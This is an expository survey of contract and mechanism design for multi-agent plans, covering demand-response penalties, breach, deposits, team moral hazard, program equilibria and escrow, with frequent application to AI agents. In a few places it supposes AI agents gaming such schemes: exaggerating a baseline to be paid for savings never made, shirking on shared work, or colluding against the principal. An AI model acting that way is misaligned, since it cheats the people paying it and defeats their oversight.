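Electricity companies sometimes pay customers to use less power during a shortage, which is called demand response. No single customer matters much, but the cuts must add up to a target. *Contract Design for Energy Demand Response* (Meir, Ma and Robu, 2017) presents a VCG mechanism for choosing the customers. In its simplest contract, a customer commits to cut consumption by ℓ units and pays a fixed penalty f if it cuts less. A more lenient version charges a proportional penalty for small shortfalls and the full penalty only for large ones.

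The company publishes the contracts, and each customer bids the payment it would want for accepting one. The company picks the cheapest set of bids whose commitments add up to the target M. It pays each selected customer its VCG payment upfront, which is how much more the other customers' winning bids would total if that customer had not bid. It later collects penalties from customers that fell short of their commitments.

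A customer's best bid is its true cost of taking the contract, which is what it would spend on preparation plus the penalty it then expects to pay. The customer reports only this amount, not a success probability, which is easier than what Porter and colleagues' mechanism requires. It still has to estimate its own reliability to calculate the amount.

Suppose M is 200, f is 50, and three customers can each cut 100 at no cost, with success probabilities of 1, 0.9 and 0.7. Their honest bids are 0, 5 and 15. The company picks the first two and pays each 15, so it pays 30 and expects 5 back in penalties. It misses the target 10% of the time. If it instead picked two customers at random and paid 50 for each completed cut, it would spend about 87 on average and miss the target about 26% of the time.

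The bids also put a ceiling on the chance of failure. If every contract carries the same penalty f, then

P(target missed) ≤ (sum of the winning bids) / f.

Each honest bid is at least f times that customer's chance of falling short, so the sum of the bids is at least f times the sum of those chances. The target can be missed only if somebody falls short, so the chance of missing it is at most the sum of the bids divided by f. In the example this bound is 5/50, or 10%, which equals the true chance. The bound does not require failures to be independent, so it holds even if a heatwave or a software fault makes many agents fail at once.

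The bound can be loose for a plan that needs many agents. For ten agents that each succeed 95% of the time and spend nothing on preparation, the bound on the chance of failure is 50%, but the true chance is about 40% if failures are independent. A larger penalty does not always lower the bound. In the example with three customers, raising f to 500 raises the bids to 0, 50 and 150 but leaves the bound at 10%. The bound falls only if customers can use effort to become more reliable.

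Meir, Ma and Robu point out a further risk of paying upfront. If the payment is larger than the penalty, agents may take contracts they do not plan to keep. Suppose the company's only alternative to one customer is a generator that costs 80, and the penalty is 50. A customer that intends to do nothing can honestly bid 50, since the penalty is its only cost. It wins, receives 80, pays back 50 and keeps 30, and the company still has to run the generator. The mechanism's truthfulness does not prevent this, but the company can prevent it by setting the penalty at 80 or more.

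The organiser must also know what each customer would have consumed without a contract. *Mechanism Design for Demand Response Programs* (Muthirayan, Kalathil and colleagues, 2017) studies the case where it does not. A customer can then overstate its usual consumption and be paid for a cut it never made. In the paper's simpler scheme, customers report their usual consumption, and the organiser calls on each with probability α. Customers who are called receive r for every unit by which they consume less than they reported, and customers who are not called pay a penalty if they consume less than they reported.

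If a customer overstates its consumption by one unit, it gains the reward r when called, which happens with probability α. When not called, it has to waste a unit of electricity at the retail price e or pay a penalty at least as high. Exaggerating brings no expected gain if αr ≤ (1 − α)e, so α can be at most e/(r + e). With a reward of 0.6 and a retail price of 0.2, the organiser can call on no more than a quarter of its customers, so it has to recruit about four times as many as it needs. An AI agent that sells a saving, such as lower use of a shared computing cluster, could exaggerate in the same way.

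### Leaving at a stated price

The penalties so far are meant to make agents deliver. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) instead uses a penalty as the price of leaving a contract. Its *leveled commitment contract* specifies a task, a payment, and one penalty for each side. Either side can cancel at any time by paying its penalty to the other. The contract is binding in practice if the penalties are high, and commits neither side if they are zero.

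The alternative to a penalty is to list in the contract every event that would change the parties' obligations. Sandholm and Lesser object that the parties may not foresee the events, that the number of combinations grows too quickly, and that a party has a reason to lie about an event that only it can see. With a penalty for leaving, an agent needs to consider only its own situation, and nobody has to verify its reasons.

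In the main example, a buyer wants a task done and a seller can do it. Each will later receive one outside offer. The buyer's is a price drawn uniformly from 0 to 100, and the seller's is a payment drawn uniformly from 0 to 110. No binding contract can work, because the seller wants at least 55, the average of its outside offer, and the buyer will pay at most 50, the average of its own. But both gain from a contract with a price of 52.5 that lets either side back out for a penalty, 30 for the buyer and 20 for the seller. The buyer then expects to spend about 45.8 instead of 50, and the seller expects to earn about 61.7 instead of 55.

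These figures allow for strategic behaviour. In the example, the seller decides first. An offer above 72.5 would cover its penalty, but the seller stays unless the offer exceeds 87, because the buyer might leave and pay it 30. With an offer of 80, the seller gets 60 by leaving. Staying brings it 52.5 if the buyer also stays and 110 if the buyer leaves. The buyer leaves 22.5% of the time, so staying is worth about 65.4 on average. Parties therefore sometimes keep a contract that both would be better off without.

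Sandholm and Lesser prove that a leveled commitment contract can raise both sides' expected payoffs above those of any binding contract. The proof requires that outside offers be bounded and that one side's offer have some chance of turning out better than the other side's average offer. The option to pay a penalty and leave also saves computation, because an agent can accept a job on a rough estimate, or before it has found subcontractors, and leave if a closer calculation shows that the job is a mistake.

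### When breach is efficient

Legal and economic writers call a breach of contract *efficient* when it leaves the parties better off in total than keeping the contract would. *Automating the Dispute Resolution in Task Dependency Network* (2013) distinguishes two ways this can happen. An accident, such as a strike, can make the work more expensive, or a new buyer can appear who values the work more. If the penalty equals the loss a breach causes others, an agent will breach only when it gains more than they lose.

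A fixed penalty achieves this only on average. In Sandholm and Lesser's example, a seller with an offer of 88 gains 88 − 20 − 52.5 = 15.5 by breaching. If the buyer's only replacement costs 100, the buyer loses 100 − 20 − 52.5 = 27.5, so together they lose 12.

In a joint plan, the efficient penalty for leaving also depends on how much the other agents have already done. In Zhang and de Weerdt's two-agent example, suppose that the centre settles payments at the end and that agent 2, which would make 1 from the plan, gets an offer to make 5 elsewhere. It would gain 4 by leaving. If agent 1 has not started, it loses only its expected profit of 1, so agent 2 should leave. If agent 1 has already spent 8, it ends with −8 instead of 1, a loss of 9, so agent 2 should stay. With a fixed penalty of 3, agent 2 would leave in both cases, and with a fixed penalty of 5, it would stay in both. A penalty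 that rises from 1 to 9 when agent 1 completes its action leads to the efficient choice in each case.

Sandholm and Lesser also suggest penalties that rise over time, mainly to stop agents from endlessly leaving and rejoining contracts. They note that one agent's exit can make it worthwhile for another to leave a different contract, which can set off a chain of exits. This is the strongest reason to deter breach in a plan with many dependent parts. The agent that leaves pays its direct partner, but agents further along the chain may lose just as much, and the penalty is too low if it doesn't include their losses.

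An agreed exit has one advantage over a default: the agent announces it, so the centre can look for a replacement before anyone else spends money. But an agent will announce its departure only if the price of leaving is no higher than the penalty it expects for defaulting silently. If the centre notices only half of silent defaults and charges 6 for each one it notices, the expected penalty is 3, and agents will default silently whenever the price of leaving is higher than that.

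The parties also need to know the penalty beforehand. *Automating the Dispute Resolution in Task Dependency Network* argues against penalties that a court sets after the breach, because software agents could not then work out when to keep their commitments. If the penalty depends on the victim's loss, the possible victim has to announce that loss in advance, which gives it a reason to exaggerate. A fixed amount avoids this, but *Designing Electronic Markets for Defeasible-based Contractual Agents* (2013) objects that an agent may be able to legally escape a stated penalty unless the penalty has some legal basis.

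### Deposits

A penalty has no effect if the centre cannot collect it. An AI agent may have no assets, or it may drop its identity after a default and return under another name. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) analyses markets where agents lack persistent identities, so it supplements its reputation model with deposits that agents forfeit if they default.

A deposit can be smaller if the centre also holds the payment until the work is done. An agent that does nothing then keeps the payment w only if nobody notices, and otherwise forfeits its deposit D. Joining in order to do nothing brings no gain if

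D ≥ w(1 − d)/d.

For a payment of 2, the deposit must be at least 2 if the centre detects half of all failures, and about 0.22 if it detects 90% of them. With perfect detection, no deposit is needed, because withholding the payment until delivery is enough. Deposits of this size are set only to deter failure, not to compensate other agents for what they have spent. Deposits also favour agents with money over reliable ones, because a reliable agent without capital cannot join.

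Holding the payment protects the buyer, but a dishonest buyer might deny that it received the work. *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, 2018) therefore proposes a protocol that takes a deposit from both sides in the sale of a digital good. A *smart contract*, a program on a blockchain that holds and releases money, manages the deposits. If the seller sends false data, it forfeits its deposit. If the buyer submits a false complaint, the seller gets paid and the buyer forfeits its deposit. If the buyer submits meaningless data, both lose their deposits and the buyer also loses its payment, so a buyer willing to lose that money can make an honest seller lose its deposit.

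Software usually cannot check whether physical goods or open-ended services have been delivered. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) settles disputes over delivery by a wager, in which each side bets that it can convince an arbiter of its honesty. The contract is secure for certain sizes of wager, provided the arbiter tends to favour honest parties. Suppose that each side stakes s, the winner takes both stakes, and the honest side wins with probability h. The honest side expects to gain (2h − 1)s, so a larger stake helps it if h is above one half and hurts it if h is below.

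Several designs for AI agents now include deposits. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes an open standard for agents' jobs, with rules for holding payments, posting collateral, filing claims and reimbursing users. It deliberately separates these rules from the estimation of risk, leaving others to work out how large the collateral should be. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents could deposit computing time instead of money and forfeit it if they violate a contract, but leaves the details to future work. Under the deterrence condition, such a mechanism would have to estimate the agent's gain from defaulting, its chance of success if it tries, and the chance that somebody notices when the work is missing.

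## Theorems on plans that need every agent

A centre can take a deposit or collect a penalty only if it knows which agent failed, and often it sees only the joint result. *Mixed Strategies in Combinatorial Agency* (Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan, 2014) gives the example of a message that passes through several routers with different owners. The sender learns whether the message arrived, but rarely how much effort each owner put into forwarding it. A company that has several AI agents build one program may learn only that the program doesn't work. If the centre pays everyone according to the joint result, each agent has some reason to leave the work to the others. Economists call this problem *moral hazard in teams*.

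### How failure compounds

A plan that needs ten agents, each 95% reliable, succeeds only about 60% of the time, and one that needs twenty succeeds about 36% of the time. For a ten-agent plan to succeed 95% of the time, each agent must be about 99.5% reliable.

Compounding also makes shirking hard to detect. Suppose an agent that makes no effort still delivers half the time, because a careless attempt sometimes passes. The plan with ten agents then fails 40% of the time if everybody works and 68% of the time if one agent shirks. A single failure is therefore weak evidence that anybody shirked, and it doesn't identify who did.

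The centre can offer each agent a bonus if the whole plan succeeds. An agent's *marginal contribution* is the amount by which its effort raises the plan's chance of success. As Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani (2026), in *Settling the Complexity Landscape of Multi-Agent Contracts with Binary Actions*, explain, the smallest bonus that makes an agent work is its cost divided by its marginal contribution. If each of n agents has a cost of c, and its part succeeds with probability δ when it works and γ when it shirks, the bonus is

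c / (δⁿ⁻¹(δ − γ)).

With c = 1, δ = 0.95 and γ = 0.5, an agent working alone needs a bonus of 2.2, one in a team of ten needs 3.5, and one in a team of twenty needs 5.9. The average income per agent is 2.1 in all three cases because the larger bonuses are paid less often. A larger team increases the risk that an agent does its part and gets nothing because another agent failed.

### Sharing the whole output

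Agents could also do without a centre and divide whatever they produce. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that such a team suffers from free riding. Suppose that two agents choose how much to work. Each unit of work adds 1 to the output, and doing *a* units costs an agent *a*²/2. The surplus, which is the output minus the costs, is highest when each agent does one unit, which produces 2 at a total cost of 1. But if they split the output equally, each agent keeps only half of what its extra work produces, so it stops at half a unit. The surplus is then 0.75 instead of 1.

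No other way of dividing the output solves this. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border 2004) gives a full proof, based on the following argument. Suppose the output is a small amount ε below the efficient level. Any of the n agents could have caused the shortfall and saved about ε in effort, because at the efficient level the effort needed for a little more output is worth as much as that output. To deter all of them, the rule has to cut each agent's pay by about ε, or nε in total. But the agents share all the output, which has fallen by only ε, so their total pay can fall by only ε.

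An outside party can make efficient effort an equilibrium by keeping what the agents forfeit. In the example, it could pay each agent 0.9 if the output is at least 2 and nothing otherwise. An agent that does its full unit of work makes 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and one that does any less loses the whole 0.9. When both do their full unit, the outside party keeps 0.2. Holmstrom sees running an incentive scheme whose budget does not balance as a new role for the principal. He suggests that firms that partly separate owners from workers therefore have an advantage over partnerships that share everything.

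However, the outside party now profits from failure. If the output is 1.9, it keeps 1.9 instead of 0.2, so it can afford to bribe an agent to hold back. The scheme also assumes that agents are risk-neutral. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) finds that it does not generally produce efficient effort from risk-averse agents, and proposes a "massacre" contract that punishes all but one agent after a poor result. This contract works in a wider range of cases than any other that balances the budget. But if ten agents that are each 95% reliable signed it for a plan that needs all of them, they would trigger the punishment 40% of the time even if none shirked.

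Holmstrom's theorem applies to agents that can adjust their effort by small amounts. Sharing the output can work if each part is either done or not done, and the plan always succeeds when all the parts are done and always fails otherwise. An agent that drops out loses its whole share, so the output only needs to be worth more than the team's total costs. Even then, an agent will do its part only if it expects the others to do theirs.

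### Everybody works, or nobody does

Eyal Winter published a theorem about this difficulty in 2004 and restated it in *Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter, 2024). In an example with two agents, each can work at a cost of 1 or shirk at no cost. The plan succeeds with probability 1 if both work, 0.5 if one shirks, and 0.25 if both shirk. The centre sees only whether the plan succeeded.

If agent 2 works, agent 1's work raises the chance of success by 0.5, so agent 1 needs a bonus of 2. With a bonus of 2 each, the agents expect the following profits, with agent 1's profit listed first.

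| | Agent 2 works | Agent 2 shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 works | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Agent 1 shirks | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Joint effort is an equilibrium because neither agent gains by shirking alone, but joint shirking is also an equilibrium. If agent 2 shirks, agent 1's effort costs it 1 and raises the chance of success by only 0.25, which is worth 0.5 to it.

To eliminate the second equilibrium, the centre must make one agent willing to work even if the other shirks, which takes a bonus of just over 4. The other agent can then count on its partner and will work for just over 2. The agents are identical and do the same work, yet one earns about twice as much as the other. Equal bonuses of 3 would cost about the same in total but would not prevent joint shirking, because an agent whose partner shirks expects 0.5 from working and 0.75 from shirking. Equal bonuses rule out joint shirking only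 if each is above 4, for a total of just over 8. This matters where fairness rules limit differences in pay, as they commonly do. *Equal-Pay Contracts* (Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues, 2026) starts from that situation.

In a larger team, the centre can put the agents in order and pay each one enough that it would work if all those before it worked and all those after it shirked. Suppose that working costs each of ten agents 1 and that every shirker halves the chance of success. The first agent then needs a bonus of just over 1,024, the second just over 512, and so on down to just over 2 for the last. These bonuses total about 2,046, compared with 20 for bonuses that only make joint effort one of the equilibria. Winter proves that the cheapest rewards of this kind differ for every agent exactly when a technology has *increasing returns*, meaning that each additional working agent raises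 the chance of success by more than the one before.

### Why honest reports do not settle the matter

Neither agent in Winter's example has anything to hide. The centre knows their costs and chances of success, as it would after perfectly honest reports, and the agents know them too. What agent 1 doesn't know is what agent 2 will do. If agent 1 has a bonus of b and believes that agent 2 will work with probability π, it gains by working only if

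π > 4/b − 1.

With a bonus of 3, agent 1 will work if it thinks the chance that agent 2 will work is better than one in three. With 2.5, it needs more than 60%. With 2, the slightest doubt makes it shirk. A recommendation from a trusted mediator does not change this calculation, because if agent 2 is going to ignore the recommendation, agent 1 should ignore it too. If agent 2 announces that it will work, that helps only if agent 1 believes it, which is why experimenters have language models play games such as Weakest Link. A commitment that takes effect only if the other agent also commits would address the doubt directly.

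Honest reports still help in choosing the right plan. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) describes cycling teams whose riders know much more than their managers about their own form on a given day. The sprinter Mark Cavendish complained that on one stage his team worked for an unwell leader while he himself was strong. With honest reports, the managers could have known whom to support, but each rider would still have decided how hard to pedal.

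### What hidden effort costs the centre

Winter assumes that the centre wants every agent to work. *Combinatorial agency* (Babaioff, Feldman and colleagues, 2012) lets the centre choose which agents to motivate, given what success is worth to it. The paper compares *complements*, agents whose effort matters more when the others work, with *substitutes*, agents whose effort matters less when the others work. The centre can pay agents but not fine them.

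In one example of complements, a plan has two parts that must both succeed, each handled by a different agent. Working costs each agent 1, and its part succeeds with probability 3/4 if it works and 1/4 if it shirks. The plan succeeds with probability 9/16 if both work and 3/16 if one shirks. Each agent's marginal contribution is therefore 3/8, so each needs a bonus of 8/3, paid when the plan succeeds, to make working worthwhile. The centre expects to pay 3 in total, whereas it would pay 2 if it could see effort and reimburse it.

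As a result, the centre gives up some worthwhile plans. The agents' effort is worthwhile if success is worth at least 4 to the centre, but the centre motivates them only if it is worth at least 6. It never motivates just one of them, because a lone worker adds only 1/8 to the chance of success and would need a bonus of 8. Babaioff and colleagues prove that with any number of identical agents whose parts must all succeed, the centre should motivate either all of them or none. A slight drop in the project's value can therefore lead the centre to stop motivating the whole team. If one successful part is enough, the best team grows by one agent at a time as the value rises.

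They measure the loss from hidden effort by dividing the centre's profit when it can see effort by its profit when it cannot, at the project value where this ratio is largest. For substitutes the ratio is at most 2n. For identical agents whose parts must all succeed it is

(δ/γ)ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 − γ/δ,

which has no upper limit. It is 11/3 in the example with two agents, and nearly 20,000 for ten agents of the same kind.

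The second figure is less serious than it looks, because the ratio is largest at the value where the centre is indifferent between motivating everyone and motivating no one, and its profit there is close to zero. With ten agents, the centre expects to pay 15 instead of 10, so the extra cost is still half a unit per agent. The value at which it starts the plan rises by half, from about 178 to 266, just as it rose from 4 to 6 with two agents. Most of the increase in these values from two agents to ten comes from compounding failure, which would raise them even if the centre could see effort.

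These costs also depend on Babaioff and colleagues' favourable assumption that, if a contract has several equilibria, the centre can choose the best one and "suggest" it to the agents. Winter's ten-agent example shows how much more the centre may have to pay if it cannot rely on the agents to follow the suggestion.

Later work avoids this problem for substitutes. *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2025) shows how to turn a contract with one good equilibrium into a contract whose equilibria all give the centre at least a fixed fraction of the original profit. The guarantee also covers the patterns of behaviour that agents settle into by trial and error, so it suits agents that learn. For complements, the paper compares only the best equilibria with one another, so it gives no protection against every agent shirking.

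### Choosing the team and what to tell it

Finding the best team is easy when every part must succeed and the parts succeed or fail independently. Babaioff and colleagues show that, with equal costs, the centre can rank the agents by δ/γ, the factor by which effort improves their chances, and then compare only n + 1 teams: nobody, the first agent, the first two, and so on. The problem is much harder when success depends on the agents in more complicated ways. For one class of problems with some complementarity, Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee a useful fraction of the best profit, because the possible shortfall grows exponentially with the number of agents. They conclude that substitutability is crucial for finding good contracts efficiently.

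The centre may also know more than the agents about how hard the project is. *Transparency in Team Contracts* (Dütting, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the centre should tell them what it knows. If agents are substitutes, telling them everything always secures at least three quarters of the profit from the best disclosure policy, because the centre can drop agents that contribute little under the actual conditions. If they are complements, dropping an agent may ruin the project, and full disclosure can cost the centre its entire profit.

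The paper's example of this has two agents, with costs of 2 and 4, and two equally likely states of the world.

| | Nobody works | Only agent 1 works | Only agent 2 works | Both work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First state | 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Second state | 0 | 20/21 | 0 | 20/3 |

In the first state, each agent adds 6 to the output if the other works. Agent 1 therefore needs a share of 2/6 and agent 2 a share of 4/6, which leaves nothing for the centre. In the second state, they need 3/10 and 7/10, which again add up to 1. If the agents don't know the state, they go by their average contributions and accept 6/19 and 28/41. These shares add up to slightly less than 1, so the centre makes a profit.

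That profit is only about 0.009 on an expected output of 7.33. The example proves that the ratio of profit under secrecy to profit under openness can be infinite, because profit under openness is zero, but the gain is tiny. This is a poor reason to keep AI agents uninformed about a shared plan, especially if the information would help them do their parts.

### Seeing the parts

Most of these difficulties ease if somebody can observe more than the joint result. Babaioff and colleagues point out that the centre doesn't have to watch every agent all the time. If it checks an agent with probability q and pays c/q when it finds the agent working, the agent expects to recover its cost c. In Winter's example, the centre could check each agent one time in ten and pay just over 10 for observed effort. Each agent would then gain by working whatever the other did, and the centre would expect to pay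 just over 2 in total. The centre needs no fines or deposits, but its check must be able to tell real effort from pretended effort.

Checking whether each part succeeded is often easier. Winter's probabilities fit a plan in which each part always succeeds if its agent works and succeeds half the time if the agent shirks. If the centre pays for each successful part separately, just over 2 per part is enough to make an agent work whatever its partner does, so joint shirking is no longer an equilibrium. The total payment is about 4.

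Letting agents see one another's work can help even if the centre can't see it. Babaioff and colleagues cite a model in which agents learn something about their peers' effort before choosing their own. In this model, more such information lowers the centre's cost if the agents' efforts are complements and makes no difference if they are substitutes. Suppose agent 2 in Winter's example sees whether agent 1 worked. With a bonus of just over 2, agent 2 works if agent 1 did and shirks otherwise. If agent 1 shirks, the chance of success therefore falls from 1 to 0.25, so a bonus of just over 4/3 is enough to make agent 1 work. The table compares the totals. Every payment except those in the first row has to be slightly higher than shown.

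| Arrangement in Winter's example | Total expected pay | Is joint shirking also an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Centre sees only the joint result, equal bonuses | 4 | Yes |
| Centre sees only the joint result, unequal bonuses | 6 | No |
| Centre sees whether each part succeeded | 4 | No |
| Agent 2 sees whether agent 1 worked | 3.33 | No |
| Centre sees effort, always or in random checks | 2 | No |

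### When the agents collude

A bonus for joint success gives agents a common interest, so agreements between them can help the centre. Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan note that under the best contract in which each agent definitely either works or shirks, no group of agents can all gain by departing from the plan together. With bonuses of 2 in Winter's example, two agents that can make a binding agreement will both work, because that brings them 1 each instead of 0.5. If one owner runs both agents, it considers how each agent's effort affects both bonuses, so a total bonus of just over 8/3 is enough for it to have both work.

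Collusion is more dangerous when payments depend on what agents reveal about each other. If the principal rewarded agent 2 for reporting that agent 1 had shirked, agent 1 could pay agent 2 to keep quiet. Baliga and Sjöström (1998), in *Decentralization and Collusion*, study agents that work in sequence, share information the principal lacks, and can collude. If the agents had unlimited funds, they could agree on whatever was best for them as a group, however the principal divided the payments between them. Limited liability restricts what they can pay one another, so the principal can influence a colluding team by choosing which agent receives the surplus.

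## Theorems on conditional and self-executing commitments

In Winter's example, joint shirking persists because each agent works only if it is confident that its partner will. An agent could address this doubt by committing to work if its partner makes the same commitment. If the partner declines, the agent doesn't have to work. But two commitments that depend on each other can be circular, so theorists first had to find a form of commitment that always leads to a definite result.

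### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), agents submit programs instead of choosing actions. A computer can both run a program and read it as a file to compare with other files. In the paper's example, two programmers each decide whether to open their private disk space to public use. Suppose sharing lowers the owner's payoff by 1 and raises the other programmer's by 3.

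| | Agent 2 shares | Agent 2 refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 shares | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Agent 1 refuses | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each agent does better by refusing, whatever the other does. Both therefore refuse and get 0, although each would get 2 if both shared. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

Now suppose agent 2 submits a program that shares if the other program is identical to it and refuses otherwise. If agent 1 submits the same program, the texts match and each agent gets 2. If agent 1 submits anything else, agent 2's program refuses, so agent 1 gets at most 0. Neither agent gains by changing its program, which makes the pair a *program equilibrium*. The idea predates the term, since *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) finds the same program in a 1984 paper by McAfee.

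The program is also safe to submit, because if the other agent submits a program that always refuses, this one refuses too and loses nothing. An agent in Winter's example has no such protection if it works while its partner shirks.

Tennenholtz proves a general version for any number of agents. An agent's *punishment level* is the most it can secure when all the others act to keep its payoff down. The agents can sustain any choice of strategies, random or not, that gives each of them at least its punishment level. They do this by all submitting the same program, which plays the chosen strategies if the texts match and punishes any single agent whose text differs. Game theorists call such results *folk theorems*. The familiar ones concern repeated dealings, where agents cooperate because they fear punishment later, whereas here the punishment comes in the same round.

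The proof assumes that agents carry out whatever actions their programs select. Tennenholtz notes that the computer running the programs need not have the authority to execute those actions.

### Cooperating with a program that looks different

A test for identical text fails if one programmer adds a blank line. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a program that responds to the other program's behaviour instead of its text. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. Two such programs simulate each other in a chain that ends when one of them cooperates outright, and every program further up the chain then copies that cooperation. If ε is 0.05, the chain has 20 steps on average, but the program also cooperates 5% of the time with an opponent that never cooperates.

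With three agents, each simulation has to simulate two others and so starts 1.9 new ones on average, and the number of simulations can grow without end. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program by Critch and colleagues that avoids simulation. It cooperates only if it finds a proof, below a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Critch and colleagues proved that two copies of this program cooperate if the permitted length is large enough, even though the condition looks circular.

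### Commitments that contradict each other

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) describes two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises, because each price would have to be $50 below the other. The paper avoids this contradiction by making each commitment depend on the other side's commitment rather than on the resulting action. If each shop promises to charge $50 less than the price printed in the other's advertisement, both charge $450.

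They use the term *commitment device* for anything that fixes an agent's action in response to the other side's device, such as a program, a contract or a lawyer with known habits. They prove that every game with two players and finitely many actions has a set of devices whose equilibria produce every feasible combination of payoffs that gives both players at least their punishment levels. The devices are voluntary, so a player can always choose its action without committing.

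This goes further than Tennenholtz's result because the players can randomise together. Suppose two agents want a machine that only one of them can use. If both fight for it, each gets 2. If one fights and the other gives way, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both give way, both get 0. Each agent does better by fighting, whatever the other does, but tossing a fair coin to decide who gives way would give each agent 5 on average. Tennenholtz's programs randomise separately, and their best symmetric strategy is to fight with probability 5/8, which gives each agent 3.125 on average.

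Kalai and colleagues have each agent submit a number between 0 and 1 along with its commitment. The device adds the two numbers and drops the whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. A result below 0.5 could give the machine to agent 1, and any other result could give it to agent 2. An agent that picks its number at random knows the draw is fair, whatever the other agent picks, as long as the other agent hasn't seen that number. The loser would still prefer to fight for 2, so this works only if the device controls what the loser does.

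Fighting also remains an equilibrium, so the theorem shows which outcomes commitment makes possible but not which one agents will agree on. Kalai and colleagues suggest that agents can settle this by talking. Cheap talk can help two agents choose the same binding contract, although it cannot make them keep a promise.

### Mediators that act for agents

Agents can get a similar result without reading each other's programs if they trust a mediator. Myerson's mediator only recommends actions. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) study a mediator that follows rules announced in advance and acts for every agent that authorises it, but cannot force anyone to take part.

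In the disk-space example, the mediator could announce that it will share for both agents if both delegate to it, and refuse for an agent that delegates alone. If the other agent delegates, an agent gets 2 by delegating and at most 0 by acting directly. If the other agent acts directly, an agent that delegates gets the same payoff as if it had refused directly. Delegating is therefore never worse than acting directly.

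Monderer and Tennenholtz mainly seek outcomes that are stable even when groups of agents deviate together, and they show that mediators can achieve this in many settings. In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz compare mediators that have different information about the agents' choices, and find a natural class that makes fair and efficient outcomes stable against such groups. But a mediator can remove the need for an agent to obey only when it can perform the action itself. For example, a mediator with the password can open disk space, but it cannot drive an agent's lorry. Experiments are needed to learn how language models use mediators and contracts.

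### Contracts that need enough signatures

An *assurance contract* binds those who sign it only if enough of them do. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple case in which a buyer and a seller at an estate agent's office can each sign any of many contracts. A contract takes effect only if both sign it.

The same device can start a larger plan. Suppose each of ten agents loses 1 by doing its part and gains 3 if all ten parts are done. Without a contract, an agent that starts work loses 1 if anyone else holds back. Under a contract that requires all ten signatures, an agent that signs gains a net 2 if everyone signs and loses nothing otherwise, so it doesn't need to believe that the others will sign.

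However, one missing signature cancels the contract. If each agent signs with probability 0.95, independently of the others, all ten sign about 60% of the time. If the plan can succeed with eight parts and the contract requires only eight signatures, it takes effect about 99% of the time. But the lower threshold brings back free riding. An agent that expects eight others to sign will prefer to stay out, because it then gains 3 without spending 1.

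A sponsor can give parties more reason to sign a contract by promising to pay signatories if it fails. Madmon and Tennenholtz give an example in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*. Two owners choose whether their negotiating agents will use ordinary language or a structured format. Both lose 2 if the formats differ. If both choose language, the first owner gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both choose the structured format, the first gets 3 and the second gets 5. A mediator promises 8 to an owner that chooses language while the other chooses the structured format. Language is then better for each owner whatever the other does, so both choose it and the mediator pays nothing.

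In the plan with ten agents, if the sponsor promised each signatory 0.1 in the event that the contract fails, signing would be strictly better than staying out. The sponsor pays nothing if all ten sign and 0.9 if one does not.

An assurance contract removes doubt about who has committed, but somebody must still enforce the commitments. In Winter's example, nobody sees whether an agent worked, so no contract could enforce a promise to work.

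### Programs that hold the money

In *escrow*, a neutral party holds a payment until somebody meets an agreed condition. A smart contract can automate this. In Zhang and de Weerdt's two-agent example, suppose agent 1 agrees to pay 1.5 to agent 2 and transfers that sum to the contract. The contract pays agent 2 when it receives proof of the second action, and returns the money to agent 1 if no proof arrives by a deadline.

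This solves the timing problem that VCG payments do not solve, because neither agent can take its gain and leave. If both act, each gains 0.5. But if agent 2 does nothing, agent 1 gets back only the 1.5 and loses the 8 it spent on the first action. Agent 1 could recover the 8 only if agent 2 had posted a deposit.

Smart contracts also bring Tennenholtz's idea closer to practice. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) points out that contracts on the Ethereum blockchain can inspect one another. An agent could therefore set up a payment that takes effect only if the other side's contract contains the required terms.

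### Why private information still blocks agreement

Agents that can make binding commitments may still miss a good agreement because they hide their costs or abilities. In Myerson's trading example, the seller's value is 0 or 80 and the buyer's is 100 or 20, with even odds, so trade is worthwhile unless the seller's value is 80 and the buyer's is 20. If they trade whenever it is worthwhile, they gain a combined 35 on average.

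A seller whose value is 80 then sells half the time, so it must expect a payment of at least 40 to take part. A seller whose value is 0 can collect the same 40 by claiming 80. Similarly, a buyer whose value is 100 can gain at least 40 by claiming 20. To keep both honest, the arrangement must let each of them gain at least 40 by telling the truth. Each of these two types occurs half the time, so their combined gains must average at least 40, but trade yields an average of only 35. Without outside money, honest agents will therefore miss some worthwhile trades.

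According to *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013), agents that make conditional commitments after learning their types can reach only incentive-compatible payoffs. To reach other payoffs, they also need some way to prove their types.

Proof creates a new risk, because the other side can exploit what it learns. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries that dispute a territory. Suppose the territory is worth 1 and war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. Country 2 wins with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.4 if it is weak, and country 1 thinks there is a 20% chance that it is strong. A weak country 2 would accept a share of 0.3, but a strong one would demand 0.7. Country 1 does best by offering 0.3 and risking war.

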